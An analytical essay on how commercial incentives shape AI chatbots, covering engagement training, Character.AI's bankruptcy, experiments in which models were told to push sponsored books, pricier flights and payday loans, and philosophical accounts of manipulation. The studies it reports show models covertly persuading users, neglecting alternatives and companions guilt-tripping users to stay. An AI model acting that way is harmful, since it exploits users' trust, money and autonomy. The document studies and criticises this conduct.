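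After the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The suggestion lapsed until, months later, reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but OpenAI launched HH based on about a week of favourable numbers. It seems to have wanted stronger evidence before interrupting long sessions than before shipping a more engaging model.

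### Does the business model cause the design?

The studies from Chai and Meta are good evidence that training a chatbot for engagement increases engagement. It is much less clear that a company's source of income determines whether it trains for engagement. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. In April 2025, ChatGPT carried no advertisements and relied mainly on subscriptions, but OpenAI also tracked return visits. If companies with different sources of income track much the same metric, replacing advertisements with subscriptions may change their chatbots less than critics of advertising hope.

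Similar businesses also produce quite different designs. Among the five commercial companion apps in the audit of farewells, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies, although it had openly trained its chatbot to keep people talking. Apps differ in their models, instructions, users and founders as well as in how they make money, so the contrast with Flourish can't be attributed to income either.

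Some of these habits may come from the training text alone. Lovers in fiction often beg each other to stay, and a model playing a lover may imitate them whatever its owner charges. Irvine and colleagues write that Chai's chatbot was bland when trained on ordinary conversations, so they deliberately used novels and other literature, which made it more captivating. Joshi and colleagues accept that dark patterns can emerge from a model without anyone intending them, but argue that the differences between platforms show that design choices still matter. That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that companies make those choices for money.

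### Two hours a day, and bankrupt

High engagement does not reliably produce profit. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. According to the chief executive's sworn declaration to the court, summarised in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about two hours a day on it. In August 2026 it brought in $5.3 million, including $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, but lost $8 million to $9 million.

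Computing costs were Character.AI's largest problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing figures from 404 Media, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026. That is about 58 cents a month for each of 12 million users, while revenue in August, a record month, was about 44 cents per user. Subscriptions and adverts did not cover the cost of two hours of chat a day.

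To cut costs and raise revenue, the company replaced its own models with cheaper ones based on freely available models, and added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Monthly advertising revenue grew fivefold in 13 months. Financial trouble therefore seems to have pushed the company towards income that grows when users spend more time in the product or buy on impulse, which is nearly the reverse of the usual claim that such income drives the design from the start.

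In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames its difficulties on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Families of young users had sued it, and from October 2025 it phased out open-ended chats for under-18s, who may have been some of its keenest customers. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports that the company's banker said lawsuits and regulation put bidders off. But according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company said in its own filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

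CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.ai's intellectual property, which would not by itself have kept the app open. When Character.ai filed, it said that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and that it would otherwise wind the platform down.

The bankruptcy shows that engagement can be a poor way to make money, but the company could still have had an incentive to pursue it. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, and a large, devoted audience must have been part of the appeal. As far as outsiders can tell, not every companion app loses money this way. Chai AI (2026) announced in July that its revenue was running at $100 million a year, well above Character.AI's, though revenue alone doesn't show whether a company is profitable.

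### A comparison that would isolate the effect

When a company introduces advertising in some countries before others, researchers could test whether it changes the product's replies. They could send the same messages from both groups of countries, before and after the change, and count teasers, closing questions and farewells that press the user to stay. A rise only in the countries with adverts would be strong evidence that advertising caused it. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against an effect, because the company may use one model everywhere, so that adverts in America change the replies people get in Norway.

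Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment that gives 30 small teams identical copies of an open model, the same budget and similar groups of consenting adult users. They would randomly assign ten teams to earn a bonus for return visits, ten for subscription income, and ten for what users think of the product a month later. After several rounds of development, independent testers who didn't know which team had which bonus would count the same behaviours in all 30 chatbots. Testing an untouched copy of the model would show how much of the behaviour comes from the training text alone.

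This would test only what teams do when their income depends on different things, without the investors, lawsuits and rivals that a real company faces. It needn't be very expensive, though. Chai lengthened its users' conversations by adding a small model that picked among ready-made replies, so even teams with little computing power could probably produce visible differences within a few months.

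## Can a chatbot steer what people buy?

A company that sells advertising has a reason to influence both how long its users stay and what they buy. A chatbot is well placed to influence purchases because people tell it what they want, how much they can spend and what worries them. The best evidence that a chatbot can change which products people choose comes from an experiment with e-books.

### Choosing a book

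For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a real catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced from $2.99 to $10, and picked one to receive after the study. A fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored", meaning only that the software had chosen them at random for promotion.

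Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b). The chatbot showed its suggestions in a swipeable row, with the sponsored book first. In one version of the chatbot, the model described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. They also added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to one of these three versions, and in another they told the model to hide what it was doing.

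| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
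| Chatbot told to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using the search page picked one only slightly more often, and the neutral chatbot did not raise the share significantly above the search page's. The share jumped to 61.2% only when the researchers told the model to persuade. The neutral chatbot's share was about 7 points above chance, and the instruction to persuade added another 34. A book's position in the list therefore mattered little, and most of the increase came from what the model said. Position might matter more for batteries, since people have less reason to look past the first option.

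The five models did not differ significantly in any version. Evidently, any of them could sell books when told to, so a provider would not need an unusually persuasive model.

The result looks very different from Google DeepMind's experiments, where a model with a covert goal sometimes moved people less than information cards did. But DeepMind's participants had already stated a view, and few people have a settled view on which of five unfamiliar novels to read. Salvi and colleagues also asked their participants not to look up the books elsewhere, so the chatbot was almost their only source of information, whereas a real shopper could read reviews first.

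### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

Salvi and colleagues used three newer language models to label the persuasive tactics in the conversations, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. The plainly persuasive chatbot almost always praised the sponsored book beyond what the catalogue justified. It also often linked that book to the reader's tastes, and wrote an average of 67 more words about it than about the others.

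The chatbot also described unsponsored books less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common for these books, and flat, perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. To take an invented example, the chatbot might call a sponsored thriller perfect for someone who loves unreliable narrators, but describe an unsponsored one only as a crime novel set in Oslo.

These two ways of neglecting the alternatives predicted people's choices better than any kind of praise did. But the researchers didn't control when the models used each tactic, so they can't be sure that the neglect caused the choices. A reader who already liked the sponsored book may have led the model to say less about the others. Still, the finding suggests that anyone auditing a shopping chatbot should read what it writes about unsponsored products. A check for false claims would have missed most of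 the steering, because demonstrably false claims were rare.

### What people noticed

The detection score is easy to misread. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had were asked which books the system had favoured. Their score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who said they had noticed none scored zero.

Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did could usually tell which books it was promoting, as on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two percentages gives the score of 17.9%.

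The score of 35.1% with labels is stranger, because the labels told people which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that a chatbot that openly labels sponsored books isn't biased, and answered accordingly. The score would then understate how many people knew about the sponsorship.

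The labels and warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from labels. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, running the labelled version in February 2026, three weeks after the unlabelled one. The results suggest that labels might help somewhat but leave most of the effect in place, since even a 12-point fall would put the share at around 49%.

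Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. The secretive chatbot used fewer of the tactics that work, and its share of sponsored choices was 20 percentage points lower than the open one's. But it still steered far more people than the neutral chatbot did, and few of them noticed, so a company worried about complaints might prefer it to the open one.

### Did the readers lose anything?

Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant a choice between the book and a dollar in cash. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences between versions were not significant. The researchers take this as a sign of "genuine conviction", because people the chatbot had only pressured should have been more likely to take the money.

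This is some evidence against serious harm, but the test is crude. A hypothetical reader might value the sponsored book at $3 and the book they would otherwise have chosen at $6. They would refuse the dollar in both cases, so the test would not detect their $3 loss. Most participants took the dollar, which suggests they didn't care much about any of the books.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let people choose again. In all three persuasive versions, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of the around one-third who had first kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels all along. There was no significant change on the search page, so people seem to mind hidden promotion more when it comes from a chatbot.

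The design also kept any harm small. The books were free to the participants, and because the sponsorship was random, a sponsored book was on average as good as the rest. Real sponsorship isn't random. Sellers can afford to pay the most for promotion when each sale brings them a large profit, which may be because the price is high. But an advertiser might also pay to reach just the people who would like its product.

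The experiment therefore shows that a model told to sell can redirect a minor choice in one sitting. It doesn't show how well this would work for a mortgage, or after a year of using the same chatbot. Repeated use could lead people to trust the chatbot's recommendations more or to discount them.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's advertising, as OpenAI describes it, is closer to the neutral version of the chatbot than to the persuasive ones. The company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), each ad is labelled, appears separately from the answer and does not influence it. Someone asking about recipes might see a meal kit ad below the reply.

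ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads were available in 89 countries and that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The advertiser count is cumulative, so it includes businesses that tried one campaign and stopped. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the late August count as 20,000.

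ChatGPT's separation of ads from answers is partly technical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the reply and another that searches for suitable ads, using a language model to interpret the chat and select candidates. What users write about their problems therefore helps determine which ads they see, even if advertisers have no influence over the answer. Depending on the country and the user's settings, earlier conversations can also affect the choice of ad.

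Only people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see ads. Some of them can't afford a better plan, and a bad purchase would hurt them most, although plenty of well-off people use the free version too. Free users can turn ads off, but then they get fewer messages a day. Unlike the privacy switches discussed earlier, this opt-out has a drawback even for users who find it.

OpenAI said at the start that it would not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. If that works, someone who tells ChatGPT about their anxiety should see no ads in that conversation. The first test covered only logged-in users. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reports that by May, advertisers in the United States could also reach people who had not logged in. OpenAI has much less information for guessing the age of someone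 without an account.

### Do the ads work, and are the answers independent?

Most published figures on whether ChatGPT's ads sell things come from OpenAI and companies that measure advertising for its customers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer it attributed to ChatGPT than it typically paid through search advertising. In another case, 93% of visitors who reached a leather-goods company through the ads were new to the company.

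Neither figure shows that an ad changed what anyone bought. Someone who asks ChatGPT about losing weight, sees the WeightWatchers ad and joins might have joined that week anyway. A more useful result in the same report is a statistically significant increase in sales for a wellness brand called Dose. To measure such an increase, a company has to compare sales with and without the ads, for example by showing them in some regions and not in others. OpenAI is exploring such regional experiments with its partners. But these are success stories that OpenAI chose to publish, so they can't show what a typical campaign achieves, and they don't include whether the buyers were pleased with what they bought.

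Outsiders could check the claim that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers by opening many free accounts, turning ads off in a random half, and asking the same shopping questions in each. If answers named advertisers more often in the accounts with ads, the claim would be false. Advertising money could also change the answers in all accounts, which this comparison would miss, so the testers should also check whether ChatGPT mentions a company more often once it starts to advertise.

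OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep ads separate from its chatbot's answers, because mixing them could lose the trust of its more than one billion weekly users. An early study, *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), found that including ads in a chatbot's replies slightly lowered the model's performance on some standard tests. According to the summary of that study in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people often failed to notice the ads but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them.

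Some newer ad formats let sellers reach people through conversation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks on an ad chat with an AI agent sponsored by the business. The Korean news report 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, says that only some American advertisers have access, and that OpenAI labels these chats and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers.

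A Sponsored Agent resembles the labelled, persuasive chatbot in the book experiment, where 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book. But someone who clicks on a mattress company's ad and talks to its agent presumably expects a sales pitch, whereas the book chatbot was supposed to help people search a whole catalogue. The risk is greater if the agent looks and sounds so much like ChatGPT that users forget which one they are talking to.

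### A flight at twice the price

The sponsored books cost no more than the others. A separate line of research tests whether models will recommend a sponsored product that is plainly worse value. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work with twelve models, ten of them freely downloadable and the other two older OpenAI models. (This is Andreas Maier, a computer scientist, and not the Maier who reanalysed the nudge studies.)

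In the main test, the model plays a booking assistant for a travel site, and its system prompt mentions a sponsorship deal with three airlines. A simulated customer wants to fly to Mumbai. The options are two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with rates ranging from 17% to 81%.

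The rate depends on which model classifies the replies. GPT-4o's classifications produced the 46.9% figure, while two other models put the rate at 65% and 71% for the same replies. Some replies evidently discuss both flights without clearly recommending either.

The team then added one short request to the customer's message and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

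| What the customer adds | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

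The paper's title credits the table, but the request for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The sponsored flight was never the cheaper one, so a model that followed this instruction would give the right answer with or without a table. Asking only for the cheapest flight worked nearly as well, and the study didn't test asking only for a table.

This matters because people often can't choose on price alone, as when they buy a mattress or health insurance. A table would help these buyers by making the chatbot give the same facts about every option, which would counter the neglect of unsponsored books that Salvi and colleagues observed. It wouldn't help if the model left a good product out of the table or chose columns that favored the sponsor's product.

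The customer's wealth also affected the recommendations. When the site earned a 1% commission, GPT-3.5 recommended the expensive flight to 15% of customers with $500 and 93% of those with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed these rates by only a few percentage points. The model's recommendations seem to reflect an assumption that rich people wouldn't mind paying more, though they got almost nothing for the extra money. A chatbot that stores a user's job and holiday plans can roughly estimate what they can afford.

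Maier, Sopa and colleagues report a more alarming result from a different test, in which a system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders and the customer described money trouble. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 95.8% of their trials. The researchers counted any reply that contained certain words, including "payday loan", as promotion, so they would have counted even a reply advising against such loans. They read 30 replies and concluded that this error was rare. Even if all 30 were classified correctly, the error rate could be as high as about 10%, but most of the replies must still have promoted the lenders.

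These results show what models do when a business tells them about its sponsors, and most of the twelve models are small or old. The results are most relevant to the many travel sites, shops and lenders that can run a chatbot on a cheap model and write the system prompt themselves. They don't suggest that ChatGPT treats its users this way.

### Does a chatbot favour its maker's products?

A provider can also steer purchases without an advertiser by having its chatbot recommend the company's own products. Google, for example, makes both Gemini and phones, and Microsoft makes both Copilot and the office software it comes with. The book experiment couldn't detect this kind of favouritism because none of the companies that made the five models had a stake in which book people picked.

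Researchers could measure steering by putting the same question to several companies' chatbots. Suppose Gemini recommended a Google phone in 40 of 100 answers, while rival chatbots did so in 25 of 100 (the numbers are invented). The gap would suggest favouritism, since the phones are the same whichever chatbot answers. It wouldn't show whether anyone at Google had asked for it, though buyers would be steered either way. A company may train its model on many of its own help pages and announcements, and the model could pick up a preference from them, much as OpenAI's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins.

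### When the agent does the buying

In the experiments so far, a person saw the options and made the final choice, or could have. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can buy things through accounts the user has connected, can also make that choice. If the user has told the agent to go ahead, its first pick becomes the default purchase, and the user has to intervene to get anything else.

Research on defaults suggests that many people won't intervene, especially because they may never learn what the alternatives were. In the book experiment, people could at least see the other books in the row, even if the chatbot described them unenthusiastically.

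In the flight test, the sponsored flight cost about $750 more, using the middle of each price range. If an agent chose it 46.9% of the time and nobody checked, travellers would pay about $350 more per trip on average. This is a rough illustration, not a forecast for Dots, because the rate comes from other models under a system prompt that mentioned sponsors.

Sellers also have a reason to aim advertising at agents rather than people, because a labelled ad beside an answer is worthless if nobody is looking at the screen. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver advertising to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. It cites work on bias towards sponsors in AI agents and on whether the wording of a tool's description affects which tool a model selects.

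Few studies have directly measured whether chatbots steer what people buy. Halimeh and colleagues found that agents followed defaults on a simulated shopping site, and the flight studies measured recommendations to imaginary customers, but none of these studies let an agent spend a real person's money. A company with a purchasing agent could randomly assign consenting users to an agent that buys its first pick, one that asks them to approve that pick, or one that shows three options in a table before buying. It could then compare what people paid, how many items they returned, and whether they would buy the same thing again after seeing the alternatives.

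An agent could also make shopping fairer. Few people will remember to ask for a neutral comparison every time they book a flight, but a user could tell an agent once to ignore sponsorship and buy the cheapest acceptable option. If the agent followed that instruction, the default would favor the user on every later purchase.

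## When is steering by design wrong?

Steering isn't wrong in itself. A shopping agent that ignores sponsors by default steers the purchases of everyone who doesn't change the setting, and hardly anyone would object to that. A default that favours sponsors relies on the same inertia. An objection to a particular design therefore has to rest on how it influences people or on the results for them.

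### The cafeteria argument

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine the director of a cafeteria who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put something first. She could choose the order she thinks is best for her customers, a random order, the order that will make them as obese as possible, or the order that gives them what they would have chosen anyway. Few people would defend the random order or the fattening one. Giving customers what they would have chosen anyway sounds respectful, but if their choices depend on the order, there may be no such thing. The argument has four premises:

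1. Someone has to arrange the options.
2. The arrangement affects what people choose.
3. Within some range, people have no settled preference that the arranger could simply follow.
4. Arranging the options for people's benefit is better than arranging them at random or to people's harm.

Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the director may deliberately steer her customers towards what is good for them, as long as they can easily choose something else.

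Someone has to arrange a chatbot's settings. A switch that lets the company train on users' chats must start on or off, unless the company requires every new user to choose. Sunstein and Thaler rightly point out that requiring a choice is also a way of arranging the settings, and that it irritates people who would rather not choose. But a single question at sign-up is a small irritation.

The best support for the claim about unsettled preferences comes from car insurance. New Jersey's default policy was cheaper and limited drivers' right to sue, while Pennsylvania's was more expensive and included the full right. Drivers in both states could switch, yet about 20% in New Jersey bought the full right and 75% in Pennsylvania kept it. Unless drivers in the two states wanted very different things, many of them had no firm view. Some people do have firm views, though, and Sunstein and Thaler accept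 that no default would persuade most workers to save 99% of their pay. A chatbot user may object just as strongly to strangers reading their messages about an illness.

When a company borrows this argument, the weakest point is the cafeteria director's list of options. The list leaves out arranging the food to make the most money, which is the option a business is most likely to consider. Sunstein and Thaler expect competition to restrain the director, since customers will desert a cafeteria with terrible food, though they admit she still has some freedom. Competition restrains a company much less when its customers have never seen the switch that changes the default.

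It follows from the argument that a default isn't wrong merely for being a default, even if someone chose it knowing its effect. The University of Chicago, where both authors worked, once arranged to deduct parking fees from employees' pay before tax unless they objected. Practically everyone gained, including those who would have lost a sign-up form. But the argument doesn't justify every default. A company that turns training on by default because it wants the data can truthfully say that the setting had to start either on or off, but this doesn't explain why it should start on.

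The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train. That doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, a chatbot has to reply to a goodbye somehow, but it can do so without pleading with the user to stay.

### What counts as manipulation?

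Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which forces them. They disagree about what it is.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. The person may lose money as a result, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to the person's autonomy, meaning the ability to make decisions that are really one's own.

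An open guilt trip is the usual counterexample to the hidden-influence account. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and eventually she cancels. Mike hid nothing. A defender of the account can reply that Janice knew what he was doing and gave in, so she acted on a bad reason but the decision was still hers.

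*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares manipulation to adjusting another person's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks they have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move their levers away from these settings. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. When it is Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve.

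Noggle's account judges influence by the settings the influencer believes are right. Mike thinks Janice *ought* to feel guilty for worrying her parents, so under this account he isn't manipulating her, however unfair he is being. The account also has trouble with plain pressure, because a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't tricking anyone. Noggle's later paper *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) tries to explain what pressure and trickery have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle now thinks that both work by causing a mistake. Trickery causes a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure causes someone to act against their own better judgement.

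Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether the method shows that person any reason to do it. Someone can care about the person and still be careless in this sense. Klenk's examples include parents of young children and designers of well-meant nudges, who may choose a method because it works better than explaining. Manipulation is therefore not wrong by definition, and Klenk suspects that it is often permissible.

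Sunstein's own definition, quoted by Klenk, is that influence is manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently" engage someone's ability to reflect and deliberate, and the bigger the shortfall, the more manipulative it is. The word "sufficiently" is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts in a 2025 book that the everyday idea of manipulation has a precise definition. He still proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and argues that an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose. The book also covers "sludge", which means deliberately making something harder to do than necessary so that fewer people will do it.

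Researchers who study dark patterns start with the features of an interface. Arunesh Mathur, Mihir Kshirsagar and Jonathan Mayer (2021) identified six attributes of dark patterns. Four concern the choices users face. A design may make one option more burdensome than another, remove options, treat one group of users worse, or conceal how it influences people. The other two concern information, which a design may falsify or hide. These attributes are useful for inspecting a product, but a feature can have one of them and still be harmless. Showing that it is wrong requires a further argument about welfare or autonomy.

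### Four designs compared

The table shows whether each of four features counts as manipulation under each account. The first is a training switch that is on by default and sits deep in a settings menu. The second is a companion chatbot's reply to a goodbye, "Please don't leave, I need you!" The third is free service at any hour. The fourth is a general-purpose chatbot's suggestion that a distressed user call a friend. The bottom row lists each feature's dark-pattern attributes.

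| Account | Training switch already on | Guilt-laden goodbye | Free at any hour | Prompt to call a friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the company relies on users not noticing | Usually not, because the plea is obvious | No | No, unless it has a hidden purpose |
| Faulty mental states | Yes, if the company deliberately keeps something relevant from users | Yes, if someone meant to cause guilt they thought unwarranted | No, unless the company means to tempt people against their own judgement | No, if the advice is sincere |
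| Indifference to reasons | Usually | Yes, if the company keeps it only because it works | Probably not | Yes, if the company chose it only because it works |
| Too little reflection | Depends on how visible the switch is | Yes | No | No |
| Dark-pattern attributes | Unequal burdens, hidden information | False beliefs, if users think the chatbot suffers | None | None |

The accounts mostly agree about a buried switch. They disagree if the company moves the switch to the sign-up page and explains it in a sentence. That removes the hidden influence and probably allows users enough reflection. Under Klenk's account, the switch could still be manipulative if the company left it on because most people don't change such settings. Automatic pension enrolment could be manipulative for the same reason. Klenk can accept this because the account leaves open whether manipulation is wrong, but then calling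 a default manipulative in this sense does little to show that it is wrong.

The accounts disagree most about the guilt-laden goodbye. Many people would give it as their first example of a manipulative chatbot, but under the hidden-influence account it usually isn't manipulation, because it is obvious to the user. That account fits the "one more thing" teaser better, because people may take the teaser for ordinary conversation and it doesn't annoy them enough to make them want to quit. Under Noggle's account, the teaser is harmless if the chatbot has something worth hearing. Assuming the chatbot has no feelings to hurt, the guilt-laden goodbye is objectionable because it encourages guilt about abandoning a product.

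Free, round-the-clock service is not wrong under any of the accounts. It gives people another option, and a low price attracts them only if they notice it. But availability may affect whether someone calls a friend or a clinic as much as any pleading does. If a company does wrong by offering such a service, it must be for another reason, such as ignoring evidence that the service is displacing treatment people need. A design can harm people without manipulating them, so critics who call every worrying feature manipulative make their case harder than it needs to be.

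A prompt to call a friend could use the same techniques as the plea. It might movingly remind the user how much their sister worries about them. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and thinks it is often blameless, because it appeals to feeling to direct the person's attention to something that matters. The verdict would change if the chatbot recommended a particular clinic because the clinic paid for referrals.

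### Can there be manipulation without a manipulator?

If a companion pleads only because it learned to from novels, perhaps nobody at the company meant to make anyone feel guilty.

On the hidden-influence account, influence is manipulative only if someone hides it deliberately. Noggle also requires an intention, partly so that a rule against manipulation can be addressed to someone, since the manipulator, at least, always knows what they are doing. That reasoning fails for a large company, where the person who chose the training data may never have seen the plea, and the person who reads the retention figures may not know what caused them.

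One response is to treat the model itself as the manipulator, a possibility Klenk leaves open. This doesn't help users much, because reproaching a language model won't make it behave better. *Engagement-Optimized Care* suggests a more practical approach, which is to ask whether companies recognise such tendencies as foreseeable, treat them as safety problems, and refuse to let the gains in engagement outweigh the risks. This is a sensible standard for holding a company responsible, but it doesn't test for manipulation, since a company can be negligent about a design that manipulates nobody.

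It matters what the company does once it knows about the plea. If it first hears of the plea from a customer's complaint, it has a defect to fix. If it then tests the plea, finds that it keeps people in the app, and leaves it in for that reason, the plea has become the company's method of keeping customers, whoever or whatever wrote it. Klenk's account fits this case best because it requires only an aim and indifference to reasons. A team that keeps whichever version retains more users, without asking why it does, easily meets both conditions.

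The user who stayed up an extra hour lost the same sleep whether or not anyone manipulated them. Manipulation affects how much blame the company deserves, but it should remove the plea in both cases.

### Does disclosure make it acceptable?

Klenk doubts that manipulation has to be hidden, because a company could then stop manipulating people simply by telling them what it is doing. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell someone a more expensive model by asking what their colleagues will think when they see it. If the buyer sees through this, the salesman has still tried to manipulate them, and what he did shouldn't depend on how alert they were. The view that manipulation must be hidden also seems to make its targets partly responsible for preventing it. Klenk worries that governments would then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain companies.

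Knowing that they are being steered doesn't always protect people either. In one of Klenk's examples, an expert in online marketing who hadn't planned to have children starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they are appearing, but they still make her doubt her decision. In the book-buying experiment, most of the chatbot's influence likewise remained despite labels and a warning.

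There is still a good case for disclosure, because people who know about an influence can consent to it or plan around it, such as by setting an alarm or choosing another app. Disclosure can't do more than that for someone who has no alternative. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* often knew the risks already, and one assumed that companies would use her data whatever she did, so she might as well benefit.

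How much disclosure helps therefore depends on what is wrong with the design. The main problem with the training switch is that users don't know about it, and a plain question at sign-up largely fixes that. When a chatbot makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye, the problem is pressure, which a notice doesn't remove. Telling users that the chatbot is available all night wouldn't help either, because they came to it for that reason.

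### May an adult choose a clingy companion?

Some people want a jealous or needy character, and it isn't obvious that anyone should stop them. Adults watch films that make them cry and play games that trick them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives drama and games as settings where playing on emotions or misleading people may not be wrong. A user who writes "possessive boyfriend" into a character's description has agreed to be pestered, arguably more clearly than most people agree to anything online.

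The pestering is a problem because it affects a decision outside the story. When a companion begs its user to stay, the user has to decide whether to close the app and go to sleep. Someone who enjoys a jealous character at eight in the evening hasn't necessarily agreed to let it argue with them at two in the morning. They may also be more attached after six months than they expected to be when they wrote the character's description.

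The best reply is that people enter demanding relationships with other humans without having to give formal consent. But a human partner who begs someone to stay may have needs that deserve some weight, and can be hurt, reasoned with or persuaded to change. Noggle argues that genuine friendship requires giving up manipulation. If so, a company that advertises a friend but keeps the clingy goodbye for business reasons is not selling what it advertises.

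An alternative to a ban is to let the character plead as much as the user likes within the story, but provide a button outside it that ends the conversation at once and stops all messages until the user comes back. The button would have to work reliably. When one participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* told a chatbot to stop and ask no more questions, it sent yet another message, saying it wouldn't bother them. With a reliable exit, choosing a clingy companion is much more like choosing a sad film, which the viewer can stop at any time.

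### Does vulnerability change the standard?

Klenk uses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin to show that manipulation can be open. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding why. She relapses and loses the promotion. The example also shows how much depends on the target. Offering a colleague a drink is usually friendly, but here it is vicious because of what the rival knows about her and hopes to gain.

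In the same way, a chatbot's "You're leaving already?" is a minor nuisance to someone killing time on a train, but it is more serious for a person who has just told the chatbot that nobody would miss them. If the company's software has stored that remark, the company can't claim it didn't know, as a stranger offering a drink could.

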